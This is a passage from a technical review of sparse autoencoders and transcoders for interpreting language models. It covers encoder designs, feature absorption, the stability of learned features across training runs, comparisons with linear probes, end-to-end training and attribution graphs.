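The L1 penalty and the bias in a ReLU encoder both shrink the coefficients. In the pentagon example, a bias of −0.31 removed the neighbours' false readings of 0.31 but also lowered the true reading from 1 to 0.69. Three newer designs avoid this by deciding whether a feature is active separately from estimating its strength.

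TopK chooses which features stay active by ranking them. With $k = 1$, it keeps the reading of 1 unchanged and drops the neighbours. The loss doesn't penalise large coefficients, so the best coefficient is the one that reconstructs the activation most accurately. To check this, the OpenAI team took trained autoencoders, kept the same features active and recalculated the best coefficients. On average, the coefficients rose in the ReLU autoencoders but did not shift in either direction in the TopK ones. The correction closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between the two types, so shrinkage was not the ReLU design's only weakness.

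Gated autoencoders use two sets of encoder weights. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) argues that the L1 penalty is necessary for detecting features but harmful for estimating their size, so the penalty should apply only to detection. One set of weights produces a gate reading $\pi$ for each feature, and the other produces a strength. The coefficient $f$ equals the strength if $\pi$ is positive and zero otherwise. In the pentagon, the gate can have a bias of −0.31 and read 0.69, which is enough to open it, while the other weights report the full strength of 1. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) writes out the loss, which has three parts:

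$$\|x - \hat{x}(f)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi)\|_1 + \|x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi))\|_2^2$$

The first part trains the strengths without penalizing them. The second part pushes the gates shut. Because a gate is either open or closed, a small change in $\pi$ usually has no effect on the first part, so the second part alone would close every gate. The third part prevents this by requiring the gate readings to reconstruct the activation too. These readings shrink, but the third part uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so they can't distort the dictionary.

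JumpReLU gives each feature a threshold $\theta$. A reading above $\theta$ passes through unchanged, and anything else becomes zero. A threshold of 0.4 solves the pentagon example with one set of weights. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, combine this with a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active feature, whatever its strength. If a single feature has strength $a$, keeping it adds $\lambda$ to the loss and dropping it adds a squared error of $a^2$, so the autoencoder should keep it, at full strength, if $a$ is greater than $\sqrt{\lambda}$. The count of active features has no useful slope, so training uses a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an approximate slope near the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed activations better than gated and TopK autoencoders that were equally sparse.

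### What these designs leave unsolved

TopK uses the same number of features, $k$, for a full stop as for a dense technical term. A variant called BatchTopK instead fixes the total across many tokens, so some tokens can use more features than others, but the experimenter still has to choose that total. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment with 128 artificial features in which raising $k$ from 20 to 50 reduced the share that TopK recovered from 98.4% to 23.4%.

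None of the new rules removes the incentive to blend features that occur together. Blending "animal" and "dog" lowered the L1 penalty from 2 to 1.41. A penalty that counts active features would fall further, from 2 to 1, so the incentive is even stronger. Such blending is one way feature absorption arises, where a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs.

An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations better while learning a worse dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance in simple artificial data, which would be a respectable score on a language model, but BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 true features. Plain TopK recovered nearly all of them in this simplest case, but only 43% in a harder one. The OpenAI team give the extreme example of an infinitely wide dictionary with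 a separate entry for every possible activation. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time, without explaining anything.

### What the reconstruction error contains

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee found that sparse autoencoders' errors changed GPT-2 small's predictions roughly two to four and a half times as much as random errors of the same size. He replaced residual stream activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions, then with random points at the same distance from the originals. If the autoencoders had missed only unimportant details, their errors should have done less harm than the random ones.

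The choice of random points explains part of this. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and a random direction mostly points where they vary little. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, instead moved each activation along the difference between two other activations, either real ones or random ones with matching statistics. These changes generally did about as much harm as the autoencoder's errors, although the comparison varied from layer to layer. This makes the errors less mysterious, but if the dictionary had captured what matters most to the model, its errors should do less harm than realistic random changes.

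*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined the reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear map from the original activation predicted about half of the error. Features missing from the dictionary could explain this. When a missing feature is active, its contribution ends up in the error, and a linear map can recover it from the activation.

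In the middle layers studied most closely, the other half, the nonlinear part, stayed about the same size as the dictionary grew, while the linear part shrank. New autoencoders trained on each part reconstructed the nonlinear part less well, and the features they learned from it were somewhat harder to interpret. The nonlinear part may therefore not consist of features that a larger dictionary would capture. Both parts damaged the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part isn't harmless noise.

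Engels and colleagues also replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best coefficients. The total error fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed, so the single-pass encoder is probably not the main cause of that part. In some other layers the nonlinear part did shrink slightly as dictionaries grew, and the constant trend is an extrapolation beyond the sizes they tested. Still, the trend and the fixed term in OpenAI's formula are together fairly strong evidence that larger dictionaries alone won't eliminate the error.

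### Public dictionaries in 2025 and 2026

Few researchers outside the large companies can afford to train dictionaries on this scale, so much of the later work relies on public ones. Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope, which contains hundreds of autoencoders for the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, with separate versions for the chat models. It uses JumpReLU and includes transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, and models that span several layers. Google DeepMind (2025) hopes that researchers will use these tools to study problems such as jailbreaks and hallucinations. But the team also says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has made fundamental research on tools like sparse autoencoders a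 lower priority.

Qwen, the Chinese model developer, released the Qwen-Scope autoencoders in 2026 for its Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. *Qwen-Scope SAEs Unlock Actionable LLM Internals* describes autoencoders for seven models with up to 35 billion parameters, using TopK with 50 or 100 active features per token. It reports using the features to detect toxic text with an F1 score above 0.90 and to halve how often a model switches languages by mistake. These results show that the features carry useful information, but a classifier trained directly on the activations might detect toxic text just as well.

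## Whether the learned features belong to the network

A public dictionary describes a model's own parts only if its features are units that the network itself uses, not by-products of the sparsity penalty, the dictionary size or the random starting values used in training. From 2024 on, researchers varied these conditions to see which features still appeared. They also asked whether the features can do anything that a simpler tool can't.

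### Feature absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) chose a property that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that ended with a phrase like "dog has the first letter:" and recorded the activations at the word being asked about. For comparison, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples which direction in activation space best separates two classes, such as words that start with S and words that don't. They then searched the Gemma Scope dictionaries for the learned features closest in direction to each probe.

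In one dictionary of about 16,000 entries, a layer 3 feature seemed to stand for "starts with S". It detected such words with an F1 score of 0.81, and someone browsing its examples would probably accept the label. But the feature was inactive on "short", even though the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A second feature, which responds only to variants of "short", was active instead.

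The narrow feature had taken over the general one's function. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the general feature's, but it was about five times as active, so it added roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction to the residual stream. Ablating it affected the model's answer far more than ablating any other feature. After Chanin and colleagues removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe, the ablation no longer had a significant effect. So the model does use the fact that "short" starts with S, but the dictionary represents this fact through the feature for "short" instead of the general feature.

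Chanin and colleagues named this effect "feature absorption". It lets the autoencoder use one active feature instead of two, which is also why training favored a blend of "animal" and "dog". If the "short" feature includes some of the S direction, it can represent the word without the general S feature. The general feature then has to stay off, or the copy would contain the S direction twice.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed in a toy experiment that this kind of hierarchy is enough to cause the problem. They created four perpendicular features and trained an autoencoder with exactly four dictionary entries. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. When the second feature occurred only together with the first, the entry for the first switched off whenever the second was present, and the entry for the second pointed along the sum of the two features.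 The other two entries remained correct. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting.

Absorption is harder to notice than feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues had found in the one-layer model. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, "starts with L" had split into a feature for capital L and one for lowercase l. Both are easy to find, and together they cover the concept. An absorbed feature has gaps in arbitrary places, and the examples that activate it most strongly don't show these gaps. A monitor that relied on such a feature to detect deception could miss some cases without anyone knowing which.

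Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. With few active features per token, the first-letter features were usually right when active but missed many words. Allowing more active features mostly traded missed words for false alarms.

The measured rates are probably too low, because the test counts a case only if the general feature is completely off and one other feature has a much larger effect than the rest. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, by which point attention has moved the first-letter information to another token. The rates may not carry over to other concepts, because first letters are unusual in having thousands of specific words under each general feature.

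### Matryoshka autoencoders

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* proposes a remedy named after Russian nesting dolls. The dictionary has a fixed order, and training requires several of its opening stretches to reconstruct the activation on their own. If $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the copy made with only the first $m$ features, the main part of the loss is

$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_{1:m}\|_2^2$$

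In the experiments on Gemma 2 2B, $\mathcal{M}$ contained five sizes, from 2,048 to 65,536.

Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 features and "short" comes later. The smallest dictionary has no feature for "short", so the general feature has to be active on that word. A feature has the same coefficient at every dictionary size, so the general feature stays active when the "short" feature is added. Nesting does not ensure this when both features are added at the same size.

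With an average of 40 active features, the Matryoshka dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter test, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder. It also needed one feature per letter on average, while the ordinary autoencoder needed three. But it explained slightly less of the variance (70% instead of 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

A small model trained on children's stories gives a more natural example. An ordinary dictionary with 1,000 entries had a feature for female words that was inactive on "Lily", because "Lily" had its own feature. A Matryoshka dictionary also had a feature for "Lily", but its general feature for female words was still active on the name. The paper presents this as a hopeful sign that problems which looked fundamental may have simple solutions, and that seems largely right for absorption.

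Some absorption remains, though. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues tried to reduce it further in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) by replacing 30% of the input tokens with "..." during training, which breaks up words that usually occur together. For a Matryoshka autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B with 20 active features, the absorption score (higher is better) rose from 90.8 to 94.6. With 80 active features it fell slightly, from 99.0 to 97.3, so the method helps mainly when very few features are active.

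### Small and large dictionaries

Even without absorption, researchers would still have to choose the dictionary size. Bricken and colleagues had conjectured that ever larger dictionaries would approach an ideal set of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether any dictionary size yields what they call canonical units, a unique, complete and atomic set, where atomic means that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. They used eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries for one layer of GPT-2 small, and two Gemma Scope dictionaries.

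To test completeness, researchers inserted features from a dictionary of 1,536 features into one of 768, one at a time. If the reconstruction error fell, the feature carried information the small dictionary lacked. If the error rose, the small dictionary already had that information, and adding the feature counted it twice. The 657 features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the small dictionary tended to reduce the error.

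One of these new features responds to the phrase "make sure". The closest entries in the small dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. The small dictionary's error was 22% higher on text where this feature was active than on other text, while the larger dictionary's error was 13% higher. Small dictionaries therefore omit some things, as well as describing others too coarsely.

A feature in a large dictionary can combine several simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, with 2,304 entries, on the 49,152 directions in one such dictionary. It described each direction with about four of its own. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for scientists, famous people, German things, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. To check that such lists made sense, the team showed GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of the parts and asked which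 of five features they belonged to. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The parts also resembled the entries of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size, so a large dictionary partly recombines features that a small one lists separately. For example, a small dictionary can describe objects of three colours and three shapes with six features, two of them active for each object. A larger one can use nine features, one for each combination, with only one active per object. The sparsity penalty favours the nine features even if the network treats colour and shape separately.

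This makes it unlikely that simply training a larger dictionary will produce a canonical set. It is weaker evidence about whether the network has its own Einstein direction. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions it was given, and a network could well use a separate direction for Einstein that lies close to its directions for scientists and Germans. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they advise trying several dictionary sizes and picking the one that suits the task.

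### Different random starts

An autoencoder begins training with random weights. If it finds the network's own features, the features it learns shouldn't depend much on those weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 entries, on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the random seed.

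An algorithm then paired the entries of the two dictionaries one to one to maximize their average similarity. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether the pairing used encoder or decoder directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42% of the features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 entries per dictionary, 30% were. Among nine dictionaries trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

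The unmatched features were harder to interpret on average, but many had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 on a test of how well it predicts where the feature is active. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary responded to fragments inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was 0.10. A single training run therefore misses interpretable features that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activation space and not a list of the features "truly used" by the model.

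The autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed much more than the TopK ones, and earlier work on smaller L1 dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that over 90% of features recurred. But, as with the dictionaries of 2022, agreement alone doesn't make the features correct.

In the most detailed reply, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (June 2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 entries, on one layer of GPT-2. For every feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. This test is looser than Paulo and Belrose's because the encoder directions don't have to match. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other dictionaries, but most features recurred in either nearly all of them or hardly any.

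Gerasimov and colleagues also compared several types of autoencoder on the same layer:

| Type | Active features | Variance explained | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

The L1 autoencoder learned the most repeatable features of the three but reconstructed the activations least accurately. Allowing more active features in a TopK autoencoder improved the reconstruction but made the features less repeatable.

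The features that hardly ever recurred also mattered less. They were active less than half as often as the stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them to compensate. This still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable features. The unstable features mostly responded to superficial patterns, and 39% of their automatic descriptions mentioned a substring, compared with 11% for stable features. The stable features more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles or groups of related meanings.

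These features did not recur individually across runs, but the part of the space they occupied did. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by the unstable features in one run accounted for the unstable features in other runs nearly as well. The features from different runs were like different pairs of axes drawn on the same tabletop.

Gerasimov and colleagues used an artificial example to show how this can happen. They placed 80 features in general position in a 32-dimensional space and 20 more in a single plane within it. Autoencoders trained with different seeds found the 80 almost perfectly, but each of the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. The plane was crowded, and each run divided it up differently.

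The same explanation is plausible for GPT-2 but far from proven. The unstable features there had an effective dimension about 60% that of the whole space, whereas the artificial ones lay in a plane. Regions that large would overlap a good deal anyway, so the overlap between runs is weaker evidence than the tabletop comparison suggests. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results don't show that every unstable feature arises this way.

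*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that nesting the dictionary does not guarantee repeatability. Matching directions may not be enough either. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tested whether ablating matched features has the same effect on the output of DINOv2, a vision model. The share of pairs with the same effect rose from layer 6 to layer 11, and the paper recommends reporting this share alongside the number of similar directions.

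### More training data

The runs may disagree because they stop too early. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, October 2026) trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. Like Paulo and Belrose, they required both the encoder and the decoder directions to match.

For a BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that matched the 500-million-token dictionary rose from 2% to 17% and then 29%. For an autoencoder with an L1 penalty, it rose from 28% to 41% and then 47%. Reconstruction was only modestly worse with 5 million tokens than with 500 million, and with 25 million it was very close. Reconstruction error alone is therefore a poor guide to whether the features have settled.

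These figures may somewhat overstate the agreement between runs. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched features have the same position number in both dictionaries. With thousands of positions, this would be very unlikely unless the runs had started from the same random weights. If they did, the study measures only how much the features depend on the data, and runs with different seeds would probably agree less.

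Adding training data also helps only up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, and the share of features that hardly ever recurred levelled off at about 8%. Ghosh and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. They prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge on the same features, but only if the loss has a single best dictionary (apart from the order of its entries) and training finds it. If several dictionaries are equally good, more data doesn't determine which one training finds.

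More data also did not reliably improve the other measured properties. The autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens sometimes had worse absorption and worse automated interpretability scores than those trained on fewer tokens.

### Autoencoders on untrained transformers

Another check replaces the trained language model with a randomized one. Heap and colleagues did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they used the weights from before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance, either everywhere or everywhere except in the token embeddings.

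Heap and colleagues scored 100 features from each autoencoder with a test called fuzzing. A language model receives a description of a feature and text with some tokens marked, then predicts whether the marked tokens activate the feature. The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, even if the same token had appeared before. The features from this control scored close to chance, so the test does not give high scores to everything.

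Text has a sparse structure because most words and topics are rare, and a random network seems to preserve much of that structure. The shuffled-weights control on the one-layer transformer was an early hint of this explanation, because it produced many easily described features for single tokens.

The study is a stronger objection to the interpretability scores than to autoencoders. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, but not in random ones, the features became less tied to single tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. So the autoencoders found different kinds of features in trained and random models, but the interpretability scores did not reflect the difference.

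Results also depend on the kind of data. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. In chess, a concept such as a knight fork isn't a token that a random network could pass along unchanged.

Repeatability turned out to be a better test than description scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the features still got high scores for their descriptions, but most of the stable ones disappeared. With the trained GPT-2, a large share of features recurred over a wide range of similarity thresholds. This is some of the best evidence that the recurring features reflect something the network has learned, though recurrence can't show that the network uses each one as a unit in its computation.

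### Comparisons with linear probes

If the features were the network's own concepts, they should detect those concepts well. In the first-letter experiment, no Gemma Scope dictionary had features that performed as well as linear probes. Part of this gap is expected, because a probe is trained on labels and can use any direction, while an autoencoder's dictionary is fixed before the task is chosen. The autoencoder also discards any information left in the reconstruction error.

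A fairer comparison trains one classifier on the learned features and another on the raw activations, using the same labels, and tests both on new examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of comparison on a large collection of classification tasks. In their critical survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues highlight its finding that classifiers combining learned features from all the tokens in a text seemed to have an advantage, which shrank once the classifiers on raw activations could also combine information across tokens.

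Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reported better results, finding that classifiers built on Gemma's learned features did well against classifiers that used the raw activation at the last token. A last-token classifier has less of the text to use, so this may be too weak a baseline. But Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that both studies examined ways of combining tokens, and that differences in models, data and feature selection could also explain the different results.

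Narayanaswamy and colleagues recount that in March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes on learned features generalised poorly to data unlike their training data, and did worse than probes on the raw activations. This is more damaging than doing worse on familiar data, because one might have hoped that a classifier built from clean concepts would rely less on accidental patterns and so cope better with new kinds of text.

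Narayanaswamy and colleagues suspect that absorption and poor generalisation both arise because training rewards shortcuts based on words that happen to occur together. Replacing random tokens with "..." improved the average score on eight shifted datasets by about 1.5% for Pythia-160M and 2.4% for Gemma 2 2B, but probes on the raw activations were still better on both models. The case for using an autoencoder to detect a concept that somebody can already label is therefore weak.

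### Searching for unknown concepts

A probe can find only concepts that someone has thought to label. Defenders of autoencoders say a dictionary has the advantage here because it offers thousands of candidate concepts without anyone specifying them in advance. In an October 2026 survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues cite Peng and colleagues (2025) for the argument that a reusable set of features can support exploration even when it doesn't help with a fixed prediction task.

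Their practical advice is to start with a well-tuned probe when detecting a known property, and to first try directions computed from the raw activations when steering a model. Attention heads or single neurons may be better units for testing a specific hypothesis about a computation. An autoencoder is more attractive when researchers want to discover something new or ask many different questions with the same set of features.

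The survey's examples from 2026 mostly involve targets known in advance, so they support the case for discovery only indirectly. One system, LangSAE, removes features associated with particular languages from multilingual text vectors, so that a search engine can match a query with documents in other languages. Another, LatDefuse, edits features to fix answers that irrelevant documents have made wrong, but it needs the correct answer to choose the edits. A third study, on how Gemma 2 2B judges sentiment, found a gain of 37 points with one wording of the prompt and 3 points with another.

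Finding unknown concepts is also harder to score than detecting known ones, because nobody has a list of the unknown ones. The survey suggests judging individual claims instead. A description of a feature should predict the feature's activity on new examples, including some chosen because they resemble the concept but aren't instances of it. A claim about the network's own computation needs more evidence, such as interventions that rule out both damage from the reconstruction error and other routes to the same answer.

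Since each run misses some interpretable features, a researcher who is exploring a network should train several autoencoders with different random seeds and pool their features. Gerasimov and colleagues tried a version of this, merging the dictionaries from several runs, removing near-duplicates and keeping the 16,384 features that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary explained nearly as much of the variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. But keeping only recurring features would discard rarely found ones, such as the feature for Supreme Court citations.

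A feature that appears in only one run can still lead to a sound discovery if researchers can confirm it by other means, such as the decoding that explained the third base64 feature in the one-layer model.

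## Autoencoders trained on what the network computes

In a review of Conjecture's 2022 report, Sharkey listed four problems that sparse autoencoders had left open. The learned features are probably not the ones that matter most to the network. A dictionary doesn't show how its features interact. The method works poorly on attention heads that perform several unrelated functions. The L1 penalty causes shrinkage, which gated, TopK and JumpReLU encoders later reduced. Most work on the other three problems has changed what the autoencoder is trained to reproduce, or examined the weights around it.

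### A direction that later layers ignore

Suppose a layer's activations vary along two perpendicular directions, with a variance of 100 along the first and 1 along the second. No later layer uses the first direction, while the second determines the next token. A dictionary that captures only the first direction has an average squared error of 1, compared with 100 for one that captures only the second. Training on reconstruction error therefore favours the first dictionary, even though it does not help explain the model's prediction.

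The ignored direction also makes it harder to connect features across layers. The residual stream carries it forward, so a dictionary for the next layer will also contain features for it, and these will be active at the same time as their counterparts in the first dictionary. Linking features that are active together would therefore produce strong connections that have no effect on the output. The connections that do affect the output often run through an MLP layer's neurons, and neither dictionary describes that step.

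### End-to-end training

Sharkey and others at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, worked on the first problem in May 2024. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, dropped the reconstruction error from the loss. They put the autoencoder's copy in place of the activation, ran the rest of the frozen model and compared its prediction $\hat{y}$ with the normal prediction $y$:

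$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\|c\|_1$$

In the example above, leaving out the first direction now costs nothing, because the prediction stays the same.

The danger is that an autoencoder can get the right output by the wrong route. Its copy might, for instance, trigger a transformation in a later layer that the model normally uses for something else. Braun and colleagues therefore also trained a variant that has to match the activations in later layers. If the autoencoder is at layer $l$ of $N$, and $a^{(k)}$ and $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ are the activations at layer $k$ without and with the substitution, the added term is

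$$\frac{\beta}{N-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{N-1}\|\hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\|_2^2$$

The team acknowledge that this term may bring back some unimportant features. The residual stream carries useless directions to the later layers too, so the term penalizes the autoencoder for dropping them.

The team trained autoencoders with 46,080 entries on GPT-2 small and compared three at layer 6 that damaged the model's predictions by similar amounts:

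| Training | Active features per token | Features in use | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, matching later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary autoencoder needed 2.5 times as many active features as the end-to-end one to reach about the same performance. The comparison favours end-to-end training because that method optimises almost exactly the quantity in the last column. But giving the ordinary autoencoder more data or a larger dictionary didn't noticeably help.

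The worry about new routes was justified for the pure end-to-end version. Its copies at layer 6 were only 31% as long as the original activations, compared with 92% for ordinary training. The model rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it, which removes much of the difference's effect on the output. Activations in later layers were far from their normal values, and two training runs with different random seeds learned quite different features. The variant did much better on both counts, and its errors in later layers were close to those of the ordinary autoencoder, so it is the more believable of the two.

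Braun and colleagues also found a real example of a direction along which activations vary greatly with little effect on the network's predictions. At layer 10, the ordinary dictionary had a cluster of 593 features pointing away from the first principal component, while the variant had only two there. The component is large mainly because the first token of every text has an enormous activation. When they replaced its value at all other tokens with values from unrelated text, the predictions changed by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any other of the first 30 components. Some of the 593 features were still interpretable, so interpretability does not guarantee that a feature matters to the predictions.

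End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as normal training. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, got similar gains by training normally and adding the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens. On Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, this removed 20 to 50% of the damage to the model's loss. A simple rank-2 adjustment to a finished autoencoder's weights gave more than half of the benefit, so much of the improvement probably comes from repairing one simple error rather than from finding different features. Results on other tests were mixed. Detection of labelled concepts improved for ReLU autoencoders, but removal of misleading correlations got worse.

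None of these versions describes how features interact. The Local Interaction Basis, another method from 2024, addresses both problems using the Jacobian, a table of how fast each of a layer's outputs changes with each of its inputs. Transcoders instead replace the MLP layer with a sparse substitute.

### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same two halves as an autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained theirs as follows, where $x$ is the input and $m$ the output of the MLP layer:

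$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{m} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\|m - \hat{m}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

Each learned feature has an encoder direction $e$, which it reads from the residual stream, and a decoder direction $d$, which it writes back. Because layers only add to the stream, an earlier feature with coefficient $z$ directly contributes

$$z\,(d \cdot e')$$

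to the reading of a later feature with encoder direction $e'$ at the same token, leaving aside the rescaling between layers. The coefficient depends on the text, but $d \cdot e'$ is a fixed number that anyone can calculate from the weights. If it is 0.5, an earlier feature with a coefficient of 4 always adds 2 to the later reading. Between two ordinary autoencoders, the connection runs through the MLP layer's neurons, and its strength depends on everything else that is active. A link found in one sentence may be missing in the next.

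The same calculation can be applied to the model's vocabulary. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the tokens whose embeddings best matched the encoder direction included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably responds to Polish and similar surnames.

Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what some features do without looking at the text that activated them. One feature in layer 8 received contributions from features for semicolons at the current token, and from features for years, surnames and an opening bracket at earlier tokens. They guessed that it responded to semicolons in citations, and the examples that activated it most included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". This is stronger evidence than a description written after reading the examples, because the guess could have been wrong.

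Transcoder features also seem about as easy to interpret as autoencoder features. Dunefsky and colleagues rated 50 random features of each kind from Pythia-410M without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features. That difference is too small to mean much. On three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders preserved the model's loss at least as well for a given number of active features, although the team had tuned the learning rate only for transcoders.

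Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found a larger advantage for transcoders. They also introduced skip transcoders, which add a linear map $W_{\text{skip}}x$ from the input straight to the output. On Gemma 2 2B, skip transcoders scored 84.6% on the fuzzing test of feature descriptions and raised the model's loss by 0.53%. Autoencoders on the MLP output scored 80.5% and raised the loss by 1.60%. On Pythia-160M, transcoders without the linear map had clearer features than autoencoders but raised the loss more. The linear map therefore seems to account for the better loss, though the paper leaves interpreting it to later work. Feature absorption was about as common in transcoders as in autoencoders.

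A transcoder can also predict a layer's output without computing it the same way. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested whether a transcoder's output and the MLP layer's output respond similarly to small changes in the input. In Gemma 3 4B, most of the agreement came from transcoder features that closely matched a single neuron. These made up roughly half of the active features in the late layers of 13 public transcoders. The other features agreed less with the MLP layer and varied more between training runs, though many were interpretable. Connections inferred from these other features' weights may therefore describe the transcoder better than the network.

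### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers used transcoders to trace how a model gets from a prompt to its answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer $\ell$ adds up the contributions from all layers so far:

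$$\hat{m}^{(\ell)} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell} z^{(k)}$$

Cross-layer transcoders shorten the explanations. With a separate transcoder for each layer, a prompt about Copenhagen produced a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced this chain to features in layer 1. But the shorter explanation can leave out a real process. In the longer one, features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened each other from layer to layer, and if the model does this too, the shorter one misses it.

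Ameisen and colleagues first replaced every MLP layer of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder for it, which had 10 million features. The most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of the test prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still gives this figure for the method. The team used only prompts where the model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens don't inflate the figure.

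A version that agrees with the original model only half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so the team make a corrected version for each prompt. They add the transcoder's errors back as separate terms, and hold the attention patterns and rescaling factors at the original model's values. The corrected version gives exactly the original model's output, but only because the team built it to do so.

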